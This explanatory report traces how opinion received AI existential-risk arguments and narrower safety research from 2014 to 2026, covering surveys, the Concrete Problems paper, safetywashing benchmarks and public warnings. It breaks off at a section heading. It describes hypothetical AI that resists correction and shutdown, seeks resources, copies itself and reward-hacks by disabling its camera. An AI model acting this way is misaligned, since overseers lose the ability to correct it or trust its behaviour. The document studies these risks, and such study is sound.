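# How mainstream opinion has received AI existential-risk concerns and narrower AI safety work

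## What does it mean to accept part of the case for AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. These harms range from a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Many people who want chatbot errors fixed think the talk of extinction is fantasy. Others grant that a catastrophe is possible but doubt that it is close, or that anyone can usefully act on it yet. Most of the disagreement starts with the argument for existential risk, which is also the part of the case that requires people to believe the most.

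### The existential-risk argument

The worry is older than the systems that now prompt it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised it decades ago, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed. In its modern form the argument has five steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that are more capable than people, including at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
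2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from the ones people meant to give them.
3. Those systems resist correction, because a system cannot reach its goal once someone has switched it off or changed the goal.
4. People try to stop them and fail, since the systems plan better than the people do.
5. Nobody can undo the result.

Versions of the argument differ over how capable the systems have to be. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, include an "intelligence explosion" in their reconstruction, which is Good's 1965 idea that a system able to improve its own intelligence would do so repeatedly, each time more effectively. The end point is superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Carlsmith's six-premise version, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), needs less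 capable systems. They must beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and model with reasonable accuracy what holding power would let them do. Rejecting the intelligence explosion is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. It can fail because people state the goal badly, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, or because training teaches the system the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither kind of failure requires consciousness or malice, because "goal" here means only the outcome toward which a system's behavior steers.

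This scenario differs from an ordinary accident because the system would resist correction. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal intact and gathers resources, so one with a mistaken goal would tend to work against the people trying to repair it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but does not actively spread itself. If the system succeeds, the result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues think this would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives the system the access it needs, for instance to cloud computing or financial networks. Using evidence up to late 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities but were improving at several of them. They also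 found that experts disagreed widely, with some calling such outcomes implausible and others taking extinction seriously.

Carlsmith's version of the argument ends with the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, though not necessarily with anyone's death. He counts this as an existential catastrophe because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because the public dispute is mostly about extinction. The choice of definition affects who counts as a believer, since someone who expects humans to survive as bystanders in a world run by machines would qualify only under the wider definition.

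People also use p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, loosely. Carlsmith was unusually precise in giving a date. He estimated about 5% by 2070, then raised that to more than 10% in 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known figures that range from 10% to 99.9%. Many experts give no time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something vaguer, so two people who both say 20% may be predicting different things.

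### Misuse, product harms and reliability

Narrower safety work addresses misuse, product harms and reliability. People can justify it without accepting any of these five steps or believing in existential risk.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, in cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development. A swindler who clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money is misusing AI. Because the harmful intent is the swindler's, a person can worry about misuse without believing that machines could ever have dangerous goals of their own. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues treat an AI-assisted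 pathogen as one of two routes to extinction, alongside misaligned AI, so even someone who rejects the idea that AI will turn against people can fear that it will contribute to extinction.

A product harm is an injury to users or others from an AI product in ordinary use, such as when a companion chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to self-harm. The case for acting is that sellers owe some care to the people who use their products, as people already argue about cars and medicines. This argument requires a victim and a manufacturer, but it doesn't depend on predictions about AI.

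Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do, without errors or unsafe actions. A legal research tool that cites a nonexistent court case is unreliable. Even someone who thinks AI is overrated has a reason to support work on reliability, perhaps a stronger one than an enthusiast has. So does any company that wants more law firms to buy its tool.

Much of the published research is also about reliability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that go wrong when their input is messy or unusual. Papers on extinction were in the smallest of the eight groups. The review probably understates their share, because it ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where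 some safety researchers do much of their arguing. Still, its findings make it hard to maintain that safety research is mainly a project for people who fear extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also warn that this belief may lead people who reject the extinction forecasts to resist safety measures in general.

Narrower and existential safety work differ more in people's reasons for doing them than in the work itself. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of self-driving cars. A car that kills a pedestrian doesn't threaten humanity, but a method that makes the car safe might carry over to far more powerful systems, so one researcher could work on it to protect pedestrians and another to reduce existential risk. The method might also fail to carry over and leave engineers with a false sense of security.

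Some critics think the two concerns compete. According to their "distraction argument", talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI causes now. These critics usually want more action on AI, which is one reason "for" and "against" AI safety are poor labels.

### Three questions in one phrase

The phrase "taking AI safety seriously" combines three questions: whether the risk is real, how soon it matters, and what should be done. It is better to sort opinions by each question separately.

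An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A person may accept every step of the existential-risk argument but place the danger a century away, and so think hospital software should come first. Another may think the danger is real and near but oppose a particular remedy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump's stated objection to slowing AI down is that China would gain an advantage. This objection to the remedy would have the same force whether the risk were large or zero. Timing also complicates the choice of remedy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

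Some evidence suggests that people disagree about existential risk from AI mainly because they differ on causes and forecasts, not values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show, had said about AI into separate premises. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in more than 9,000 pairs and looked for the point at which each pair first diverged. About 40% of these root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present-day facts and 11% values. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether capabilities will arrive gradually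 enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast don't represent people in general, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that convinced them. But if the pattern holds more widely, telling sceptics how bad extinction would be will do little to persuade them.

Partial acceptance means supporting some AI safety work while rejecting, doubting or setting aside the existential-risk argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of these experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about a fifth of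 the sample must have agreed with both statements. Only 17% said that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Field stresses a different pattern, in which beliefs cluster into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. This is compatible with mixed views, since the camps are tendencies and many people can fall between them. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, so the survey is better evidence that mixed views exist than of how common they are.

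### An engineer, a legislator and a campaigner

Suppose a government proposes a bill requiring outside testers to examine every frontier AI model before its release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Three people support the bill.

An engineer who builds software for hospitals thinks the argument that AI could cause human extinction is confused from the first step. She is concerned that models already misread unusual patient records and that vendors evaluate their own models. She wants error rates from someone with no commercial interest in the results.

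The legislator hasn't decided whether AI could escape human control, and he supposes that if it could, his successors would have to deal with it. His constituents are losing their savings to voice-cloning fraud this year, and he wants testers to find out how easily a criminal can get a model to help.

The campaigner believes the risk of extinction is real and perhaps ten years off. She would prefer a ban on building superintelligence. She thinks testing is a weak measure, but she backs it because it might catch a dangerous model and no ban is on offer.

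A tally would count all three as supporters of outside testing, but only one of them accepts the existential-risk argument. Lawyers call such a bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practice without agreeing on their reasons for it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed it as a model for AI policy, and cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that depended on one. They acknowledge that such an agreement may break when circumstances change, and that it may produce no action at all if it covers only a vague principle such as "responsible AI". The three supporters would face the first problem if a model read patient records perfectly and refused to help fraudsters, but turned out to be able to copy itself onto other computers. The campaigner would want to block its release, while the engineer might well see no reason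 for concern.

Some people accept part of the case for AI safety without accepting all of it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% supported the standards without sharing the concern. Support for a measure is poor evidence that someone believes in a risk, and belief in the risk is also poor evidence that they support the measure.

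### Who changes their mind, and how fast

Five groups have taken part in the change of opinion since 2014: commentators, AI researchers, the public, companies and governments. They change position at different speeds, largely because doing so is harder for some than for others. A columnist can do it in an afternoon. Researchers have reputations and years of work invested in their views, and they expect evidence before changing them. Members of the public may worry about AI for a long time without acting on it, because other problems, such as the price of groceries, matter more to them when they vote. Companies can rewrite a safety policy in weeks, but they may lose customers to a rival if they delay a product. Governments have to assemble majorities and draft laws, and as Stix and Maas observe, policy shifts take time, although a scandal can speed them up.

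Governments and companies can also change their framing, meaning which aspect, cause or remedy of an issue they emphasize, without changing their policy much. For example, they can present the same test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons as a matter of AI safety or of national security.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the extinction argument to a wide readership in 2014, but the argument stayed marginal for years. As late as 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and prominent scientists and company leaders publicly warned of extinction in 2023. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. The extinction argument lost political ground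 in 2024 and 2025, while concerns about misuse and product harms kept gaining acceptance. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump pushed back. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported on a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and described AI that evades human control as a former science-fiction theme that had become a more pressing concern.

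## Why was the extinction argument dismissed before 2023, and how did safety research gain a footing?

After Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spread its warning, and reporters asked AI researchers to respond. Over the next few years, most of the responses came down to four arguments: human-level AI is too far off to matter, the fear comes from science fiction, nobody can do useful work on the problem yet, and the real experts aren't worried. People often treated these as a single argument, although some hold up much better than others. In 2016, a group of researchers tested the claim about useful work by trying to do some.

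### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known dismissal in 2015, when he was at the Chinese search company Baidu after teaching AI at Stanford and building it at Google. He told Splinter in *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might have too many people one day, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that human-level AI would take algorithms very different from the ones he knew, and he worried more about job losses.

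The joke combines a forecast about human-level AI with a claim about research. The two need separate answers because how close human-level AI is doesn't determine whether researchers have anything to work on.

Many people shared the forecast, and some had evidence for it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had tried to build a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam. When it failed, he offered $50,000 to anyone who could do better. He told the news site Inverse that 8,000 teams entered and none scored above 60%, even though the contest used only the multiple-choice questions. In October 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, put human-level AI at least decades away. As a caution, it cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within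 ten years, which took forty years to come true.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, thought the concern did not depend on how soon advanced AI might arrive. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they noted that Bostrom had never claimed a breakthrough was near. They wrote that, by the sceptics' logic, people should ignore climate change too. They also told a story that contrasts with Simon's. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

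Simon expected his invention too early and Rutherford too late, so the two stories mostly show that eminent people are bad at predicting when inventions will arrive. This weakens any case for doing nothing that rests entirely on a predicted date. Etzioni's evidence also became outdated quickly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 77% for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

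The weakest of the four objections is that the extinction argument is science fiction. In 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI, and *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects some of the replies. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and high-school debate clubs. The US Chamber of Commerce said fears of rogue AI assumed that machines could become sentient, but Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on sentience. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that AI was "a tool, not a threat", MIRI praised his account of current technology but complained that he barely addressed Bostrom's argument. Hagemann's better point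 was that nobody could quantify the risk, so officials shouldn't speak as though it were known.

Ng's claim about research was harder to answer. Russell compared AI to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as a central problem of the field. Scott Alexander quoted him in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex. The comparison persuades readers only to the extent that they think AI is like fusion. But Ng's own comparison tacitly assumes that the danger will build up slowly, as a population does, so that people can deal with it once they see it. Barack Obama assumed the same in a 2016 *Wired* interview, saying that if general AI did appear on the horizon, our children or grandchildren would see it coming "and figure it out". Those who feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves too fast for anyone to react, thought people had to do the work beforehand.

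Many researchers agreed with Ng on priorities but took the risk more seriously than he did. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI's overall effect would be extremely bad, yet 63% rated work on badly aligned goals as less valuable than work on the field's other problems, as Slate Star Codex pointed out.

### Calm engineers and worried celebrities

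In 2015, journalists often contrasted celebrities who feared AI with engineers who built it. *Popular Science* ran the headline "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". Alexander objected that such articles kept quoting the same few people, usually Ng and Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI lab. He listed ten living researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk, or about machines overtaking people fairly soon. They included Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards.

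A list compiled to prove a point can't show what most researchers believe, and some of the people on this one are poor examples of worried experts. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, expected machines to end human dominance and looked forward to it. Still, a few eminent researchers who were worried are enough to refute the claim that no real expert was. One reader objected that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to become AI researchers. Alexander replied that if the researchers are too biased to trust and everyone else is too ignorant, there is nobody left to ask.

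The rest of Alexander's post was about how little the two camps disagreed. Sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be idiotic, and the leading believers agreed on both points. Bostrom even expected human-level AI later than the average researcher in his own survey. LeCun considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but he said "we still need to think about it" and wanted panels like those biologists set up before genetic engineering became common. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another sceptic whom the press often cited, thought that even a small chance of disaster justified some effort now. By Alexander's account, both camps wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. They differed over how soon the work had to begin, which depended largely on whether they expected a hard takeoff.

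He was probably too generous. He admitted seeing less evidence than he would have liked that most researchers with opinions on a hard takeoff had understood the idea. Whether humanity would get a second chance is also a significant disagreement, even if both sides would fund the same few postdocs this year.

Researchers also had a professional reason to play the subject down. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", since funders tend to cut budgets when a field fails to meet public expectations. Talk of superintelligence, even as a warning, made AI sound much more capable than it was.

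### Etzioni's one question

In September 2016 Etzioni brought a new survey into the argument over expert opinion. He used it in an *MIT Technology Review* article to argue that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, had sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. The questionnaire's single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it.

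Eighty of them replied. None chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups, which made up 92.5% of respondents, and described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligent AI would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and had then treated a late date as a lack of concern. Russell himself was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. They wrote that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts considered superintelligent AI inevitable.

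They added that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked about the effect of human-level AI. Bostrom's survey went to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. The two surveys agreed on timing, as more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take over 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI.

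Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the main point, because asking people when something will arrive doesn't show whether they think it is dangerous. But their own figure combines merely bad outcomes with ones that end humanity, so it can't show how many researchers feared extinction. Alexander had also noted that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to answer Bostrom's survey.

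Etzioni responded on November 2, apologizing for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said they all wanted to judge the risk by data and thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he didn't explain how his question supported his headline. The wider dispute went on for years. In June 2020, Russell debated the psychologist Steven Pinker on whether AI posed an existential threat, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

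### A cleaning robot and a vase

Meanwhile, some researchers had found things to work on. In January 2015, Russell drafted an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more powerful. Thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. The letter was easy to sign because signing didn't commit anyone to a view about extinction, but it was too general to give a graduate student a specific research project.

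*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was about accidents. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and the first author, Dario Amodei, later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, but the system built and deployed for it did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by where the mistake occurred and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

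Sometimes designers reward the wrong thing. If a robot earns points only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. Amodei and colleagues called this problem "negative side effects". If the robot earns points for seeing no mess in an office, it may switch off its own camera, an example of "reward hacking".

In other cases the designers know what they want but can't check the robot's behavior often enough. The robot should throw away a candy wrapper and keep a stray cellphone, but it can't ask the whole staff about every object on the floor. "Scalable oversight" is the problem of getting good behavior from only occasional checks.

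The robot may also have the right objective and still go wrong while it learns. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but it needs to do so safely, without pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Habits it picked up in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor, where conditions differ from those of its training, a difference researchers call "distributional shift".

These problems are harder than they sound. If the designers try to protect the vase, and everything else, by penalizing the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing the room too. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing may be the worst option for a robot that is carrying something heavy. They could also penalize the robot for having influence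 over its surroundings. However, the standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes would count as a single yes-or-no choice. Amodei and colleagues proposed ways around some of these difficulties and left others to their readers, whom they hoped to recruit to the field.

Most public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligence, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The paper considered small accidents reason enough to act, since machine learning might soon run factories and health systems. It described the risk of larger accidents as harder to gauge.

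The extinction argument was still present, however. The paper cites Bostrom and credits MIRI with earlier work on several of the same questions. A passage on side effects mentions in passing the problem of an AI system that stops people from shutting it down, which is a central step in the existential-risk argument. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, supported co-author Paul Christiano. The paper also cites older work, including a 1994 proposal by Oren Etzioni and a co-author that researchers formalize Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans.

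The new description let people with very different beliefs endorse the same research. In the comments to the White House, Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, called the five problems the right ones for companies that want "better and safer real-world products". Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute submitted its own list of four "shovel ready" topics that might help with long-term dangers, including scalable oversight and reward hacking.

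*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* remained a reference point. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still organizes its account of accidents around the paper's robot example, though it notes that later researchers added the monitoring of AI systems and their effects on society. Some critics thought the framework had been too narrow from the start. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for what the categories left out. Amodei and colleagues had classified accidents by the step in the technical design that failed, and Raji and Dobbe thought such frameworks didn't adequately cover what had gone wrong in practice.

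### "Little impact on current policy"

The White House published its report on AI four months after *Concrete Problems*. In it, the National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". People often cite the report as a dismissal of them, but the Council's reason was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the concerns were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to invest in some research on the longer term.

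Later in the report, the Council quotes the full list of cleaning-robot problems. Amodei had spoken at one of the workshops that informed the report, where experts said that concerns about safety and control were among the main barriers to using AI in the real world. The AAAI similarly told the White House in its comments that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that research to make AI safer was "urgently needed". The report and the AAAI's comments are early, official examples of partial acceptance.

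MIRI called the result "very promising", though it had reason to be disappointed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, however, Hibbard (2016) mocked a passage that compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and suspected that officials knew better but didn't want to alarm the public.

The Council's reasoning was sound in 2016, when hardly anyone was proposing measures that made sense only if superintelligence was coming. It works as long as the policies that would prepare for superintelligence are the same ones that would make sense without it. But a limit on how capable a system may become is hard to justify to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

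### How wide the field became

By 2023 safety research was a large and mostly unglamorous field. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, which found that papers on extinction belonged to the smallest of eight groups, also shows what other safety researchers were working on. They searched two databases for work on AI or machine learning that mentioned variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. From the resulting 2,783 candidates, they discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, and kept 383.

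Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appeared together in the papers' titles and abstracts and found four clusters. The largest was about people and society, with terms such as trust and accountability. Another was about agents that must learn without breaking safety constraints, as in the example of the robot with the wet mop. A third was about classifiers that have to cope with noisy data, and the last was about deliberate attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. The most common kind of contribution was an algorithm tested on data, and about a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare this work to the safety engineering of aircraft and medicines, and argue that AI safety is a continuation of it.

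That picture is partly a result of the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so searching for it also turns up work by statisticians who don't consider themselves safety researchers. Requiring a safety motive excludes some of this work, but probably not all. The number of papers rose steadily from 2016, when *Concrete Problems* was published, though the paper may have contributed little to the rise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute the rise partly to the spread of deep learning, which gave researchers many more systems to worry about.

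### Safety or just capability?

This success made safety research harder to tell apart from ordinary product improvement, since both make products work better. A pointed version of this concern came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that takes extinction seriously. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, actually measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a bigger model, watch its safety scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety.

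To check, they gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce these to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

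| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of systems that outperform people | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resistance to human-written "jailbreak" prompts | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
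| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was especially strong for scalable oversight, one of the five concrete problems, because researchers were testing it using what were essentially hard exam questions.

The choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the fraction of the time it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. Only the first term measures calibration, while the second shrinks as a model that is right more than half the time becomes more accurate. A model that is 70% sure and right 60%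 of the time scores 0.25, and one that is 100% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.10, although both are overconfident by ten points. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores but only 0.20 with a measure based on the first term alone.

Truthfulness and accuracy are still valuable, and a hospital that wants fewer errors has no reason to care whether a safety team or a larger model removed them. The finding matters for deciding how to spend limited research money, since problems that disappear as models grow need less separate work, and whether to believe a company that cites its scores as proof of responsibility. Ren and colleagues also warned against assuming that capability makes AI safer overall, and the last row of the table shows why. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's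 GPT-5 may count as less safe than its GPT-2, because GPT-2 was incapable of designing a weapon.

Since 2024 researchers have tested the suspicion that safety tests measure general capability on newer models and benchmarks, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues examined tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. In one of these tests, R-Judge, models decide whether records of an agent's behavior are unsafe. The overall score rose with general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), much as Ren and colleagues would have predicted. The score also had a worse defect, since a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 real models. But the share of harmless records that models correctly judged harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge. That correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models, and it fell sharply as the researchers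 added more. A small sample can make a safety test look like a capability test, which is a reason for some caution about the 2024 results from 26 models as well.

In tests of how models choose to behave, safety mostly shows little connection with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the ratings that users gave the same models. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly lower on avoiding harm. So the work that Amodei and colleagues proposed has not become redundant as models have improved. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than their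 general progress would have predicted.

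## Why did some public warnings change the debate more than others?

While safety research was growing into a technical field, most people who heard that AI might cause human extinction heard it from public warnings. Researchers, company employees and campaigners issued at least nine prominent ones between March 2023 and September 2026. The one that spread furthest came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, who announced in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. The blogger paddo noted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the first post had 169 million views by September 13. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared it with two earlier resignation posts, which had drawn about 6 million and 1 million views.

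| Date | Warning | What it claimed or asked for | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Labs should stop training more powerful systems for at least six months | More than 30,000 signatures |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | General AI may be much closer than he had thought | No comparable count |
| May 2023 | One-sentence extinction statement | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Hundreds of signatures from AI figures |
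| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | The company puts products ahead of safety | 6.1 million views |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence would almost certainly end the human species | No comparable count |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Governments should prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | More than 100,000 signatures |
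| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | The world is in peril from AI and other crises | About 1 million views |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government should support tools for slowing AI development deliberately | More than 1,100 signatures from AI company employees |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic are gambling with people's lives | 169 million views |

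Signatures and views measure different things, because signing a letter takes more effort than scrolling past a post, and one person can view a post several times. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, not people. Coxon's first post had only about one like for every 214 views, so the 169 million views measure attention and are weak evidence of agreement.

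### The warnings of 2023

The pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked for more than most later warnings did. It called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, signed it, but no major lab paused.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that asked for much less, and people who had rejected a pause signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Geudens recalls in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (2026). It didn't propose any measures, so executives could sign it and keep building AI.

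Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. He has put the odds of disaster at 10% to 20%. People report such numbers loosely. Lichtenberg describes this one as an estimate for catastrophe, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes it as one for extinction.

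After Hinton and the signers of the statement spoke in 2023, it became very hard to argue, as people had in 2015, that real experts weren't worried. So the 2023 warnings probably changed the debate more than their modest numbers suggest. They let ministers and newspaper editors discuss extinction without embarrassment, at least for a while.

### What newspapers reported after ChatGPT

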